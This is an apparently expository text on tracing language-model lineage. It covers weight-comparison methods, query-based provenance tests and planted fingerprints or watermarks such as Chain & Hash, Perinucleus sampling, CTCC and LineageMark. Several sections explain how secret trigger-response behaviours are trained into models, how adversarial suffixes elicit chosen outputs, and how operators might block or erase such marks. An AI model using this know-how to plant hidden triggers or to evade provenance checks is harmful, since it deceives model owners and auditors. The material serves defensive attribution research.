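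Sparse merges discard most of each parent's changes. One common method, DARE, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it keeps one change in ten and multiplies it by ten, the regression still gives the right average share, but the cosine falls to √0.1, or about 0.32. That is far above chance for a large matrix, so the parent is still detectable. An investigator can recognise the method from the ratios for individual weights. About nine-tenths of them will be near 0 and the rest near 10, whereas an ordinary average gives nearly the same ratio for every weight.

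TIES, another sparse method, is harder to analyze. It keeps each parent's largest changes, decides for each weight whether the parents' combined change is positive or negative, and averages only the changes with that sign. The parents' shares therefore vary from weight to weight, and no single α describes them. The best check is probably to run TIES on the suspected parents with different settings and see whether any result reproduces the suspect model.

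Some developers stack layers from different models instead of averaging them. Shah (2026), in *Frankenstein AI outperforms rival models*, describes an 18-billion-weight model that the engineer Kyle Hessling built from 64 layers, the first half from one fine-tune and the second half from another. The result produced garbled code, so Hessling trained it briefly.

A regression that pairs layers by number would fail on a model like this, because layer 40 of the stack has no counterpart in a parent with only 32 layers. As with a pruned model, the investigator has to compare every layer of the suspect with every layer of each candidate to find where each of the suspect's layers came from. Copied layers should match almost perfectly, since stacking doesn't change their weights. But if both parents are fine-tunes of one base, a layer will closely match its counterpart in either parent. As before,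 subtracting the base's version of that layer shows which parent's changes it contains.

A missing parent is a more serious problem. Suppose R is an equal mixture of A and B, two fine-tunes that changed Q by the same amount in unrelated directions, and the investigator has never seen B. The regression correctly gives A a share of 0.5, but the cosine is only 0.71, so half of the squared difference between R and Q remains unexplained. This remainder could come from another parent or from training after the merge. The investigator can subtract A's contribution and compare what is left with the changes in other known models. If none match, the investigator should report that A contributed to R and that the rest is unexplained.

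A close relative can also be misidentified as the missing parent. If Nex-N2-Pro had never been published but a light fine-tune of it had, the regression would have identified the fine-tune as Rio's parent, with almost as good a fit.

All of these calculations require corresponding weights to be in the same positions. If someone has reordered the suspect's hidden units or internal coordinates, the investigator must undo the reordering first, for instance with the matching step in AWM.

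### Parent, child or sibling

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a score of 0.99 between models A and B can't show which is the parent. It also can't show whether either model is the other's parent, because two children of the same base may resemble each other more than either resembles a grandchild of that base.

More detailed comparisons often have the same limitation. After LoRA training, the difference between parent and child has a low rank, meaning a few directions describe all of it. A rank-16 difference is good evidence that someone used LoRA, but A − B has the same rank as B − A, so the rank doesn't show which model is the parent. Two siblings that each received a rank-16 change will usually differ by a matrix of rank 32, as would a parent and a child with one rank-32 change.

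Knowing the common ancestor, P, helps a great deal because the investigator can regress B − P on A − P, then swap A and B and repeat. The table shows the results for invented models. In the first two rows, the first round of training changes the weights by 3 units, and the second changes them by 4 units in an unrelated direction. In the third row, each sibling receives one round of training.

| True relationship | Slope of B on A | Slope of A on B | Cosine |
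| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P → A → B | 1 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| P → B → A | 0.36 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A and B are separate children of P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B is 60% A and 40% P | 0.6 | 1.67 | 1 |

A child keeps all of its parent's changes and adds its own, so its slope on the parent is 1. The parent has only some of the child's changes, so its slope on the child is lower. Siblings share nothing beyond P. In practice the slopes will be less exact, because developers who train the same base for similar purposes may change it in similar directions, and further training may partly reverse earlier changes.

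Even with exact numbers, different histories can produce the same geometry. The equal mixture of A and an unseen B has a slope of 0.5 on A, while A has a slope of 1 on the mixture. A parent of A saved halfway through A's training would give the same two slopes. An investigator who doesn't know about B could conclude that A descends from the mixture, when the mixture descends from A.

The Rio figures have a similar ambiguity. The equation R = 0.571N + 0.429Q can be rearranged as N = 1.75R − 0.75Q, so judging by the weights alone, someone could have made Nex by enlarging Rio's difference from Qwen by 75%. This would be an odd way to build a model, and IplanRio's admission rules it out. Rio's answers also suggest that Nex came first, because Rio could hardly have introduced itself as Nex and described Nex-AGI otherwise.

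### Reconstructing a family tree

*Neural Lineage* (Yu and Wang, 2024) presents two methods for identifying which of a set of possible parents a given child model came from, without a complete set of family labels. The simpler method compares the models' internal responses to the same inputs. Because fine-tuning changes these responses, it first estimates how fine-tuning would have altered each candidate's responses, then looks for the closest match to the child's. The other method trains a separate neural network to recognise parents and children from examples. Yu and Wang worked with image models and could also trace some grandparents. Because the possible parents are designated in advance, neither method has to work out which of two models came first.

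Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2025), do try to find the direction. Their method, MoTHer, uses the distance between two models' weights to judge how closely they are related. For direction it uses kurtosis, which measures how many weights lie unusually far from the average:

kurtosis = average of ((w − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

The MoTHer paper reports that outliers in a model's weights tend to become more common during broad, general training and less common during specialised fine-tuning. If one of two models was fine-tuned from the other, the one with the higher kurtosis, a measure of outliers, is therefore probably the parent. MoTHer scores every possible arrow from one model to another based on the distance between the two models, and adds a penalty if the arrow contradicts the kurtosis. It then finds the set of arrows with the lowest total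 score that connects all the models and gives each one, except the original base, a single parent.

The kurtosis rule depends on knowing what kind of training took place. Continued pretraining is general training, so it may shift kurtosis in the opposite direction and reverse the inferred order of descent. An investigator who has only two sets of weights may not know whether the second developer trained on a few thousand examples or on hundreds of billions of tokens of general text.

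A tree also cannot represent a merge, because each model in it has only one parent. If the distance from Qwen to Nex is set at 1, an exact mixture with Rio's proportions would be 0.57 from Qwen and 0.43 from Nex. The tree with the shortest total distance would then run from Qwen to Rio to Nex, making Nex a child of Rio, even though Rio was built from Nex. The malware lineage program of Ul Haq and colleagues handles merges by looking for features that a version did not get from its first parent. A similar step for models would test whether each one is a mixture of its neighbours before drawing arrows from parent to child.

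*Attesting Model Lineage* (2026), a paper for the USENIX Security conference, checks a parent and child that someone has already proposed, instead of reconstructing a whole tree. It isolates the change in weights between the two models and uses test inputs to summarise what each model has learned and what the change added. If the child came from the parent, the parent's summary plus the summary of the change should be close to the child's summary. The method covers image classifiers, image generators and language models. It is useful for checking a publisher's account of a model's origin because the weights and the model's behaviour have to be consistent with the same history.

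### Dates and one-way changes

When the weights don't show which of two models descends from the other, dates may settle the question, as they can for malware. If model A was complete before model B's training began, B is not A's parent. But release dates show only when the public could obtain a model. A company may finish a model months before releasing it, and a partner or a thief may have an early copy. If two models came out within weeks of each other, their release dates are weak evidence of order.

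Hosting sites often keep more useful records than a release date. Hugging Face, where IplanRio published Rio, stores earlier versions of each model's page, so AkitaOnRails could still read the original, which credited only Qwen, and see that the correction came about an hour after Nex-AGI's complaint. If someone else downloaded a file and recorded its hash on a certain day, the publisher can't later claim that the file contained something different. An investigator should save the weights as soon as a dispute begins, since the publisher may take them down, as IplanRio did.

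Some alterations also show which model came first. If one model's weights are rounded versions of another's, as after quantization, the rounded model is almost certainly the later one. Nobody could recover the missing digits from it, although a developer might train it further and store the result in a finer format. Similarly, if all of a small model's hidden units appear in a larger model, the small one was probably pruned from the large one, because a developer who enlarged the small model would have had to add units that fit in with the existing ones. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves no such evidence, so for two models of the same size and precision, records may be the only way to establish the order.

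## Identifying a model from its answers

An investigator who suspects that a commercial service runs a copied model can usually see only the model's replies, and sometimes the probability it gave each token. Models with shared weights should tend to answer alike, but unrelated models often do too, because their developers trained them on much the same text.

Investigators can use a model's answers to identify its parent in two ways. They can send ordinary prompts and check whether the suspect model's answers match a candidate parent's more than unrelated models' answers do. Or they can look for unusual prompts that only one model and its descendants answer in a particular way.

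### Counting matching tokens

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare ordinary answers one token at a time:

1. Write prompts that break off in mid-sentence, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". Avoid prompts with an obvious next word, because every model will give it.
2. Send each prompt to the suspect, the candidate parent and several unrelated control models, and record the next token from each. If a service picks its tokens at random, repeat the prompt and use the most frequent one.
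3. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with the candidate and with each control.
4. Test whether the suspect agrees with the candidate more often than with every control, by more than chance would explain.

The last step uses a z-score, which divides the difference between two rates by its typical random error. If the suspect agrees with the candidate at a rate p and with a control at a rate q, over T prompts, then

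z = (p − q) / √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / T)

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 62% of prompts and with the closest control on 48%. With 100 prompts, z is about 2.0, and a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal. With 1,000 prompts, z is about 6.4, and the probability falls to about one in ten billion. The formula treats the two rates as independent samples, although they come from the same prompts. Easy prompts tend to raise both rates, so the formula probably understates z.

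Each extra control adds another chance of an accidental result, so Nikolić and colleagues tighten the threshold. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 divided by the number of controls, the next smallest at most 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. With three controls at 48%, 100 prompts would be too few, because each p-value would be about 0.022 and the smallest would have to be 0.017 or less.

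The researchers tested the method on two collections of published models. One had 10 base models, each with 1 to 4 billion weights, and 100 fine-tunes. The other had 57 smaller base models and 383 descendants, though some of the family labels came from model names or similar weights instead of the publishers' statements. In the results below, "correct" is the share of named parents that were right, and "found" is the share of descendants whose parent the method identified.

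| Prompts | Larger models: correct | Larger models: found | Smaller models: correct | Smaller models: found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts identifies more parents but also produces more false matches. This is unusual for a statistical test, and it happens because the method measures similarity rather than descent. With enough prompts, it detects small similarities that come from shared training text. A z-score of 6.4 rules out a chance result from the choice of prompts, but the two models could still agree because of shared training text rather than descent.

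When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, almost every match was correct. However, they picked the non-parent candidates at random. Someone making a real accusation has usually picked a candidate because its answers already looked similar, so false matches will be more common.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls, chosen at random, the share of correct matches fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, some of which specialised in medicine or programming. A general-purpose control can make two unrelated medical models look closely related.

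Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a case in which a test wrongly linked two independent models even with ten controls. Pythia is a family of research models with public training data. Its developers trained Pythia-1.4B twice, once on the full text and once after removing duplicate documents. The two resulting models are independent, but they agreed on 80% of next tokens, while one true fine-tune of Pythia-1.4B agreed with it on only 77%. The ten controls, from Nikolić and colleagues' collection, agreed with it on between 49% and 65%. Compared with those controls, the deduplicated model looked related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. A control trained on the same text would have exposed the mistake, but few such models exist outside research projects.

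### Comparing whole replies

A full reply gives an investigator more information than a single token. LLMmap, which Pasquini and colleagues published in 2025, uses hand-written questions that reveal differences in models' knowledge and behaviour. According to Shao and colleagues, a neural network turns the replies into a vector, which the investigator compares with the vectors of known models. LLMmap needs only text from the suspect model, but hidden instructions or fine-tuning can change a model's style and weaken the match.

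ZeroPrint, which Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, introduced, measures how replies change when the prompt changes slightly. Two models might give similar answers to a question but react differently when one word is replaced by a near-synonym. ZeroPrint makes many such substitutions and converts the prompts and replies into vectors. If ΔX is the change in the prompt's vector and ΔY the change in the reply's, it uses regression to find the matrix J that best fits

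ΔY ≈ J × ΔX

J is an estimate of the model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with its input, and serves as its fingerprint.

The argument for gradients starts with a single unit whose output is Y = f(WX + K), where X is the input, W a weight, K a constant and f a curved function. The gradient is W × f′(WX + K), so W also appears outside the function. For normally distributed inputs, and using straight-line approximations of f and its slope, the paper proves that the gradient carries at least four times as much Fisher information about W as the output does. Fisher information measures how precisely someone could estimate W. The proof covers one unit with an exact gradient, whereas ZeroPrint estimates a language model's gradient from a few reworded prompts. Better evidence comes from experiments, in which the paper reports that ZeroPrint outperformed earlier text-only methods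 on LeaFBench.

### When the true parent isn't on the list

A method that always returns the closest match from a list of known models will give a wrong answer if the true parent is not on the list.

Suppose a suspect model descends from model X, which the investigator has never seen. Over 1,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with model A on 57% of next tokens, B on 44% and C on 41%. A is the closest match, and its lead over B gives a z-score of 5.9. But A may match best only because it comes from the same developer as X. If X had been tested too, it might have agreed on 75%. Sending more prompts would only increase the z-score and make the wrong answer look more certain.

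Nikolić and colleagues reduce this risk by ranking the controls alongside the candidates and naming no parent if a control comes first. This wouldn't help in the example, because A is a candidate.

In *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, Ha, Ding and colleagues add another safeguard for models that generate images. They compare features of the suspect's pictures with those from a pool of base models, test whether the suspect is a fine-tune at all, and name a likely parent only if it seems to be one. The method can therefore conclude that a model was trained from scratch, but it could wrongly conclude this about a fine-tune of a model outside the pool.

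An investigator can measure the problem by taking models of known descent, removing their true parents from the list of candidates, and counting how often the method still returns a match. The investigator can then use the results to set a minimum level of agreement, below which they report no match.

### Prompts that single out one family

Targeted methods look for a prompt that the source model answers in a way an independent model would be unlikely to match. TRAP adds a string of odd-looking tokens to a request and adjusts them, using the source model's gradients, until that model replies with a number chosen in advance. ProFLingo does the same with false answers to factual questions. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it probably descends from the source. Secret trigger-response pairs work similarly, but a developer has to train them into the model before release, whereas TRAP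 and ProFLingo work on models that are already public.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, rely on many slight preferences instead of a few fixed answers. Their method, LLMPrint, picks two tokens at random and asks the model to "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary". It then searches for extra text that makes the source model slightly prefer one of the two. If m is the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens, the search tries to minimise

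−log(1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)) + α|m|

The first term rewards a preference for the chosen token, and the second penalises a strong preference. For α below 0.5, the total is lowest when eᵐ = (1 − α)/α. If α is 0.25, the chosen token is then three times as likely as the other. A further term penalises answers that use any token besides these two.

Hu and colleagues want the preference to be slight because a close choice depends on the details of the source model's weights. Fine-tuning may reverse some of these choices, so the fingerprint combines many pairs. If an unrelated model's preferences were random, it would match the source on about 50 of 100 pairs, give or take 5, and 80 matches would be very unlikely. In practice its preferences may not be random, so the researchers set the threshold using models known to be unrelated to the source.

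In tests on five base models, 463 further-trained versions and 230 quantized ones, LLMPrint reportedly found most descendants, with a false-match rate close to zero. The descendants it missed tended to do much worse than their parents on general tests, which suggests the changes had damaged them.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

Unpublished training data can also provide a distinctive question for identifying a model. In 2024, the Stanford students who passed off MiniCPM as their own work released their version as Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Its structure and code closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from a Chinese team linked to Tsinghua University.

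MiniCPM's developers had trained their model to read characters on ancient bamboo slips in the university's collection, using unpublished images they had scanned and labelled themselves. They reported that Llama3-V could also read the characters and made the same kinds of mistakes. The students who developed Llama3-V withdrew it, and two of them apologised.

This evidence was stronger than a general resemblance because the students had no obvious way to obtain the training data. It is comparable to finding the same private source code in two pieces of malware. The shared mistakes were further evidence, since two teams might both teach a model to read the characters correctly but would be unlikely to teach it the same errors. The replies alone could not prove that the students had copied weights, because a model trained on MiniCPM's answers could have picked up both the ability and the errors.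 But Llama3-V's weights were public, so anyone could compare them with MiniCPM's.

### Using token probabilities

Some services return each token's probability along with the text, which makes other tests possible. A model calculates its scores for 100,000 or more tokens from an internal vector of only a few thousand numbers, so all its lists of scores lie in a relatively small mathematical space that depends on its output matrix. Shao and colleagues describe a method that reconstructs this space from a model's probabilities. A descendant with the same output matrix has the same space. Reconstructing the space is much harder if the service reveals only the few most likely tokens.

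Kuditipudi and colleagues use probabilities to look for traces of the order in which a model saw its training text. Models tend to remember text they saw later in training slightly better than text they saw earlier. A developer who shuffled the text before training can calculate the probability the suspect model assigns to each of a sample of passages, then check whether later passages tend to score higher. An independent model's scores should not follow that random order, even if its developer used the same text.

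The test calculates a rank correlation, ρ, between the n passages' probabilities and their positions in training, then converts it into a t-score:

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages give a t-score of 1, which is no evidence, but a million give a t-score of 10, which is very strong evidence. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the researchers also subtract an independent model's log-probability for each passage, which cuts the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

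The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, another family with public training data. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. Three of the Pythia fine-tunes with the weakest results had become much worse than the original model at predicting ordinary text.

The test also gave the right answer for the Pythia models that the agreement test had got wrong. Measured against Pythia-1.4B's training order, the true fine-tune had a p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁹ and the independent model 0.96. The test found an apparent labelling error too. Pythia-2.8B-deduped showed no trace of its documented training order but matched the order of the original, unfiltered text, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

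If a service returns only text, the investigator can estimate probabilities by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it produces the right next token. For OLMo-7B, one reply to each of 3 million prompts gave a p-value of 0.00016. If the service returns full probabilities, Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a typical test would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The test also requires a record of the order in which the developer used the training data, which few outsiders have. A developer could run the test privately or release the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

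The researchers also considered an investigator who can't query the model and has only text that it may have written, such as social media posts. One test counts phrases shared with different stages of the training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another retrains copies of the source model on its final portion of data in different orders, then checks whether the original model assigns the suspect text an unusually high probability. This test worked with 320 tokens in a very small model, but lost its power after fine-tuning on about 1% as many documents as the original training used.

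### What each method requires

| Method | From the suspect | From the candidate parent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token agreement | Next tokens for hundreds or thousands of prompts | Query access, plus control models |
| LLMmap | Text replies | Text replies |
| ZeroPrint | Text replies to original and reworded prompts | Text replies to the same prompts |
| TRAP | Text replies | Weights |
| LLMPrint | Token probabilities or repeated text replies | Weights |
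| Training order | Token probabilities or millions of text replies | Ordered training data, ideally with an independent reference model |

### Weight access against query access on LeaFBench

LeaFBench, the benchmark by Shao and colleagues, allows a direct comparison between methods that use a model's weights and methods that use only its replies. It contains 149 model instances from seven base models and covers 13 kinds of later modification. Some modifications change the weights, while others, such as hidden instructions and different sampling settings, change only the replies. The researchers compared each instance with 13 possible source models, for a total of 1,937 pairs.

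The table gives the results from the November 2025 version of the paper. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how many true descendants each method found at a 1% false-match rate.

| Method | Access | AUC | Descendants found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard-deviation curves | Weights | 0.995 | 99% |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94% |
| REEF | Weights | 0.896 | 63% |
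| Gradient statistics | Weights | 0.798 | 37% |
| TRAP | Queries | 0.712 | 23% |
| Model equality testing | Queries | 0.654 | 36% |
| LLMmap | Queries | 0.632 | 25% |
| Sentence embeddings | Queries | 0.581 | 28% |

At that false-match rate, even the best query method missed nearly two-thirds of the descendants. The methods did especially badly on fine-tuned models, where TRAP's AUC was 0.62 and the other three scored between 0.51 and 0.54. Model equality testing checks whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model, so it is better suited to detecting that a service has secretly switched models than to recognising a descendant.

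The query methods did better when the source model had already been trained to follow instructions. For Qwen2.5-14B, TRAP's AUC was 0.89 with the instruction-tuned version as the source and 0.50 with the base version. Shao and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models answer more consistently. The weaker performance with base versions is a serious limitation because publishers often build on them.

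Overall accuracy makes these methods look better than they are. Each suspect can match at most two (the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model) of the 13 sources, so always answering "unrelated" would be right for at least 85% of pairs. LLMmap's accuracy was 84% and TRAP's was 82%.

The near-perfect scores for weight methods also warrant some caution, because all the unrelated pairs involve the same seven base models, and the standard-deviation method, which ranked first here, was much less reliable in Chen and colleagues' study. Even so, the gap in scores between methods with weight access and those with query access is too wide for these problems to explain.

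LeaFBench did not include next-token agreement, LLMPrint or the training-order test in this comparison, so its results don't contradict the stronger ones reported for those methods. Nikolić and colleagues, for instance, queried small models directly, without a commercial service's hidden instructions. Before relying on any query method, an investigator should test it on known descendants of the suspected parent, with hidden instructions and settings like those the service probably uses.

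## Marks planted in a model before release

The comparisons described so far depend on properties that a model acquires by accident during training. A developer who expects copying can also deliberately add a pattern in the weights, a set of secret replies, or a statistical bias in the text the model writes. Researchers often call these additions fingerprints too, as *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* does for patterns in the weights.

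### Bits written into the weights

The idea of hiding a message in a neural network's weights goes back to Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, who worked with a small image classifier. The owner keeps a secret matrix X with one row for each bit of the message. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each weight wᵢ by the matching number in row j and adds up the products:

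bit j = 1 if Σ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the weights are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. A row of 1, −1 and 1 gives 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.7, so that bit is 1. A row of −1, 1 and 0.5 gives −0.2 − 0.1 + 0.2 = −0.1, so that bit is 0.

Each bit of the mark depends on whether a sum computed from the network's weights is above or below zero. Any set of weights produces some string of bits, so the owner has to adjust the weights until every sum has the right sign. Editing a finished network made it less accurate, so Uchida and colleagues added a penalty during training that grows when a sum has the wrong sign. A network has far more weights than its task needs, so training can usually embed the mark and still learn the task. Their classifier had an error rate of 7.97% with a 256-bit mark and 8.04% without one, and the whole mark remained readable after they deleted 65% of the parameters.

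*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) adapts the idea to language models that pass through several developers' hands. Each developer has a private key that selects groups of weights across many matrices and assigns each weight a plus or minus sign. The signed sum of a group encodes one bit. If the sum isn't at least 0.5 on the correct side of zero, the developer makes up the shortfall by spreading changes across weights that later training seems unlikely to disturb. Several matrices carry each bit, and whoever reads the mark combines them in a vote weighted by the size of each sum. Reading a mark requires only the key and the suspect model's files.

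The group tested this on three small models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Four developers each added a 32-bit mark in turn, with full fine-tuning between marks, and all four marks were intact at the end. When the weights were stored with 4 bits each, at least 29 of the 32 bits in every mark were still correct. If each bit read with a wrong key were as random as a coin toss, at least 29 would match about once in 780,000 tries.

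The threshold for accepting a claim was looser, at 24 bits out of 32. Random bits would meet it 0.35% of the time, and so did one of the 200 wrong keys that Zhang and colleagues tried. That rate is too high for checking a model against thousands of keys, but a longer mark would lower it, and the scheme also stored 512 bits without errors. Under an earlier scheme, ELLMark, 176 of the 200 wrong keys passed the same threshold. Weight marks therefore need a baseline for false matches, just as similarity scores do, and testing wrong keys provides one.

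The results may not carry over to models a hundred times larger, and training at an unusually high learning rate reduced one mark to 25 correct bits. The key also identifies weights by position, so reordering the hidden units would hide the mark until somebody undid the reordering. *SEAL* (2025) puts its mark in the internal vectors that a model produces for a few chosen inputs. It reports that, with access to the weights, an average of 0.95% of bits were wrong after changes that included fine-tuning, quantization and merging.

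### Chain & Hash, from questions to proof

An owner with only query access can use trigger-response pairs, which are questions to which the owner has taught the model unusual answers. The trouble with a simple pair is that anyone can invent one afterwards. A dishonest company could ask a rival's model a thousand odd questions, pick ten of the replies and claim to have planted them. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe a scheme from Microsoft that makes this much harder:

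1. Write ten questions. Each can be a string of ten random tokens or a sensible question that hardly anyone would ask.
2. List 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
3. For each question, join together the question, the full set of ten questions and the list of answers, then calculate the SHA-256 hash of the result. The last byte of the hash is a number from 0 to 255, which selects the answer.
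4. Fine-tune the model on the ten pairs until it gives each selected answer with a probability of at least 90%. Include ordinary questions with the model's original answers, so that the rest of its behaviour changes little.
5. Send the questions to the suspect model and count the replies that begin with the selected answer.
6. To prove the claim, reveal the questions, the answer list and the hash function. Anyone can then repeat step 3 and check the answers.

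The only way to get a chosen output from a hash is trial and error. Someone who notices that a model answers a strange question with "Sure" can't claim this as a planted pair, because the hash will almost certainly select another answer. Rewording the question gives a new hash, but every hash covers all ten questions, so the rewording also changes the answers selected for the other nine.

If an unmarked model were equally likely to give any of the 256 answers, independently for each question, the probability of ten matches out of ten would be

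(1/256)¹⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻²⁵

or about 8 in 10²⁵. Real models don't answer like this. A model can reply with anything, so the probability of one particular answer may be well below 1/256. It may also be much higher, because models have favourite ways to begin. If a model opens a fifth of its replies with "Sure" and the hash selects "Sure" for two questions, both will match by accident about once in 25 checks. The safest course is to measure the rate on unmarked models. Russinovich and colleagues found that theirs gave the selected answer less than once in 1,000 times.

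They also ask for only two matches out of ten, because fine-tuning may erase some of the pairs. If an unmarked model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching on each question, it would pass about once in 22,000 checks. Accidental matches would still be rare, but the lower threshold weakens the protection against invented claims. A dishonest claimant could keep reordering the answer list until the hash happened to select two of the model's ordinary replies, which would take about 1,500 attempts if all ten replies were on the list. A dated record of the questions and the list, made before the suspect model came out, would rule out this trick.

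When the researchers gave a marked model a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate, the planted answers disappeared. Training each question-and-answer pair alongside many such instructions largely solved this. The model then gave the planted answer to random questions more than 99% of the time under all seven instructions tested, and to natural questions an average of 83% of the time.

The researchers also fine-tuned a marked Llama-3-8B-Instruct on medical conversations and calculated how many queries an owner would need for a 99% chance of two correct answers. Most cases required one to three queries, and the worst required 25. A base model they had fine-tuned to follow instructions required 270 in one setting.

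### Thousands of marks in one model

Ten questions may be enough for one check, but asking them reveals them to the operator of the suspect service, who can then block them. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that an owner can use each mark only once.

Adding more marks can damage the model. If the question is natural and the answer is a random word, training has to change the model a lot to make that answer likely. According to Nasery and colleagues, earlier schemes could add only a few hundred marks before performance fell significantly. Their method, Perinucleus sampling, chooses answers that the model could already plausibly give. It ranks the candidates for the next token by probability, skips the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to at least 80%, and picks one of the next three at random.

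In a hypothetical example, a model continues a sentence about breakfast with "eggs" (50%), "toast" (20%), "cereal" (12%), "fruit" (5%), "soup" (2%) or "rice" (1%). The first three add up to 82%, so the planted answer would be "fruit", "soup" or "rice". To limit side effects, the method repeatedly averages the new weights with the original ones during training and mixes in text that the original model wrote.

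The researchers planted 24,576 marks in Llama-3.1-8B and report only a small drop in its scores on OpenLLM, a collection of standard tests. In a version with 8,192 marks, more than 60% still worked after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. That percentage may not hold for the version with 24,576 marks.

The price of plausible answers is that an unrelated model can hit on them more easily. In the worst case it would match a third of them, because the owner picked each answer from three candidates. Nasery and colleagues prove that the probability of more than m matches in M questions is then at most

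exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/3)²)

If the owner requires more than 60% of the answers to match, the bound is 24% with ten questions, which is useless as evidence, and below one in a million with 100. At 100 questions per check, an owner with 24,576 marks could run about 245 checks before running out.

### EverTracer and CTCC

*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) fine-tunes a model on 100 ordinary news texts instead of fixed question-and-answer pairs, then tests whether a suspect model has memorised them. The owner needs the probabilities that the suspect assigns to each text and to slightly reworded versions of it. A model that has memorised the text should assign a much higher probability to the original wording. Some sentences are also more natural than their rewordings, so the owner subtracts the difference measured on a reference model trained on similar texts. The owner sets the cut-off so that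 at most 5% of texts the model was not trained on are classed as memorised.

*CTCC* (2025), from an overlapping group at Zhejiang University, trains the model to give a fixed reply when a user contradicts their previous message. For example, the user might write that they don't like drinking water, then that they drank three bottles today. The training data also includes consistent conversations with normal replies, so that the model learns to react only to the contradiction. An owner can write as many new contradictions as needed, so exposing a few does less harm, though an operator who saw enough of them might work out the rule.

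Both papers fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca. The table shows what share of memorised texts were still recognised, or what share of triggers still worked, after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues tried two sources of news text.

| Scheme | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EverTracer, XSum texts | 96% | 15% | 96% |
| EverTracer, AG News texts | 79% | 18% | 19% |
| CTCC | 41% | 100% | 100% |
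| Chain & Hash | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The low EverTracer scores are weak evidence but not worthless, since about 5% of unfamiliar texts would also pass. Neither scheme is reliable on every model, and a developer couldn't have used the results in one column to predict those in the next.

Other changes gave mixed results. EverTracer still worked when the marked model made up only a tenth of a merge, but when Xu and colleagues pruned Llama-2, the share of recognised texts ranged from 13% to 72%, depending on how they chose what to delete. All of CTCC's triggers worked after 4-bit quantization, and 65% to 91% worked after 20% pruning. In merges, they became less reliable as the marked model's share fell.

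Two rival papers report success rates of zero for Chain & Hash, which contradicts its developers' own results. Different measures may explain part of the gap, since the developers, Russinovich and colleagues, counted repeated attempts and needed only two successes. But they usually needed just a few attempts, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of zero. The rival papers cite a 2024 version of the scheme, and the marks they tested may have been trained less thoroughly. Because the two papers share authors and report the same zeros, they aren't two independent tests. A developer who wants to rely on any of these marks should first fine-tune a few marked copies and check whether the marks survive.

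### Watermarks in the text

A statistical watermark is a slight bias in a model's choice of words. In a common design, the software that picks each token uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary in half, then favours one half. The division changes at every step, so readers don't notice the bias. Someone with the key can count how many tokens came from the favoured half. In ordinary text of n tokens, the count should be about n/2, give or take √n/2. If 130 of 200 tokens are from the favoured half, the excess is 30, more than four times the typical deviation of 7. An excess this large would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 texts.

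A watermark made by biasing the choice of tokens identifies text from one company's service, but it is poor evidence that a model was copied. The bias comes from the software that picks the tokens, and a thief who takes only the weights will run them with different software. Bao, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Yet Another Watermark for Large Language Models* by altering the weights, so that the model's text carries the mark whatever software runs the model. An investigator can then look for the mark in published text without querying the model.

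### Finding out whose copy leaked

A developer that shares a model privately with several partners can plant a different mark in each copy, as Uchida and colleagues suggested in 2017. If a model appears on a public website and gives the answers planted in partner B's copy but not those planted in A's or C's, it came from B's copy. That doesn't show that B leaked it, since somebody may have stolen it from B.

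Two partners could also compare their copies and suppress any answer on which they differ. Russinovich and colleagues would therefore give each pair of copies at least two marks in common, which would survive the comparison and identify that pair. This takes N(N − 1) marks for N copies, or 9,900 for 100 copies. A scheme limited to a few hundred marks could cover only around 20 copies.

Malware analysts have long used a similar mark. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security testers use to imitate intruders, and real intruders use it too. It puts a watermark, a number tied to the customer's licence, into the programs it generates to run on target computers. Analysts extract this number from captured samples and group those that share it. But people who crack the software can change the number, and everyone who uses the same cracked copy may have the same one, so samples with matching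 numbers may come from one customer, one criminal group, or many unrelated people.

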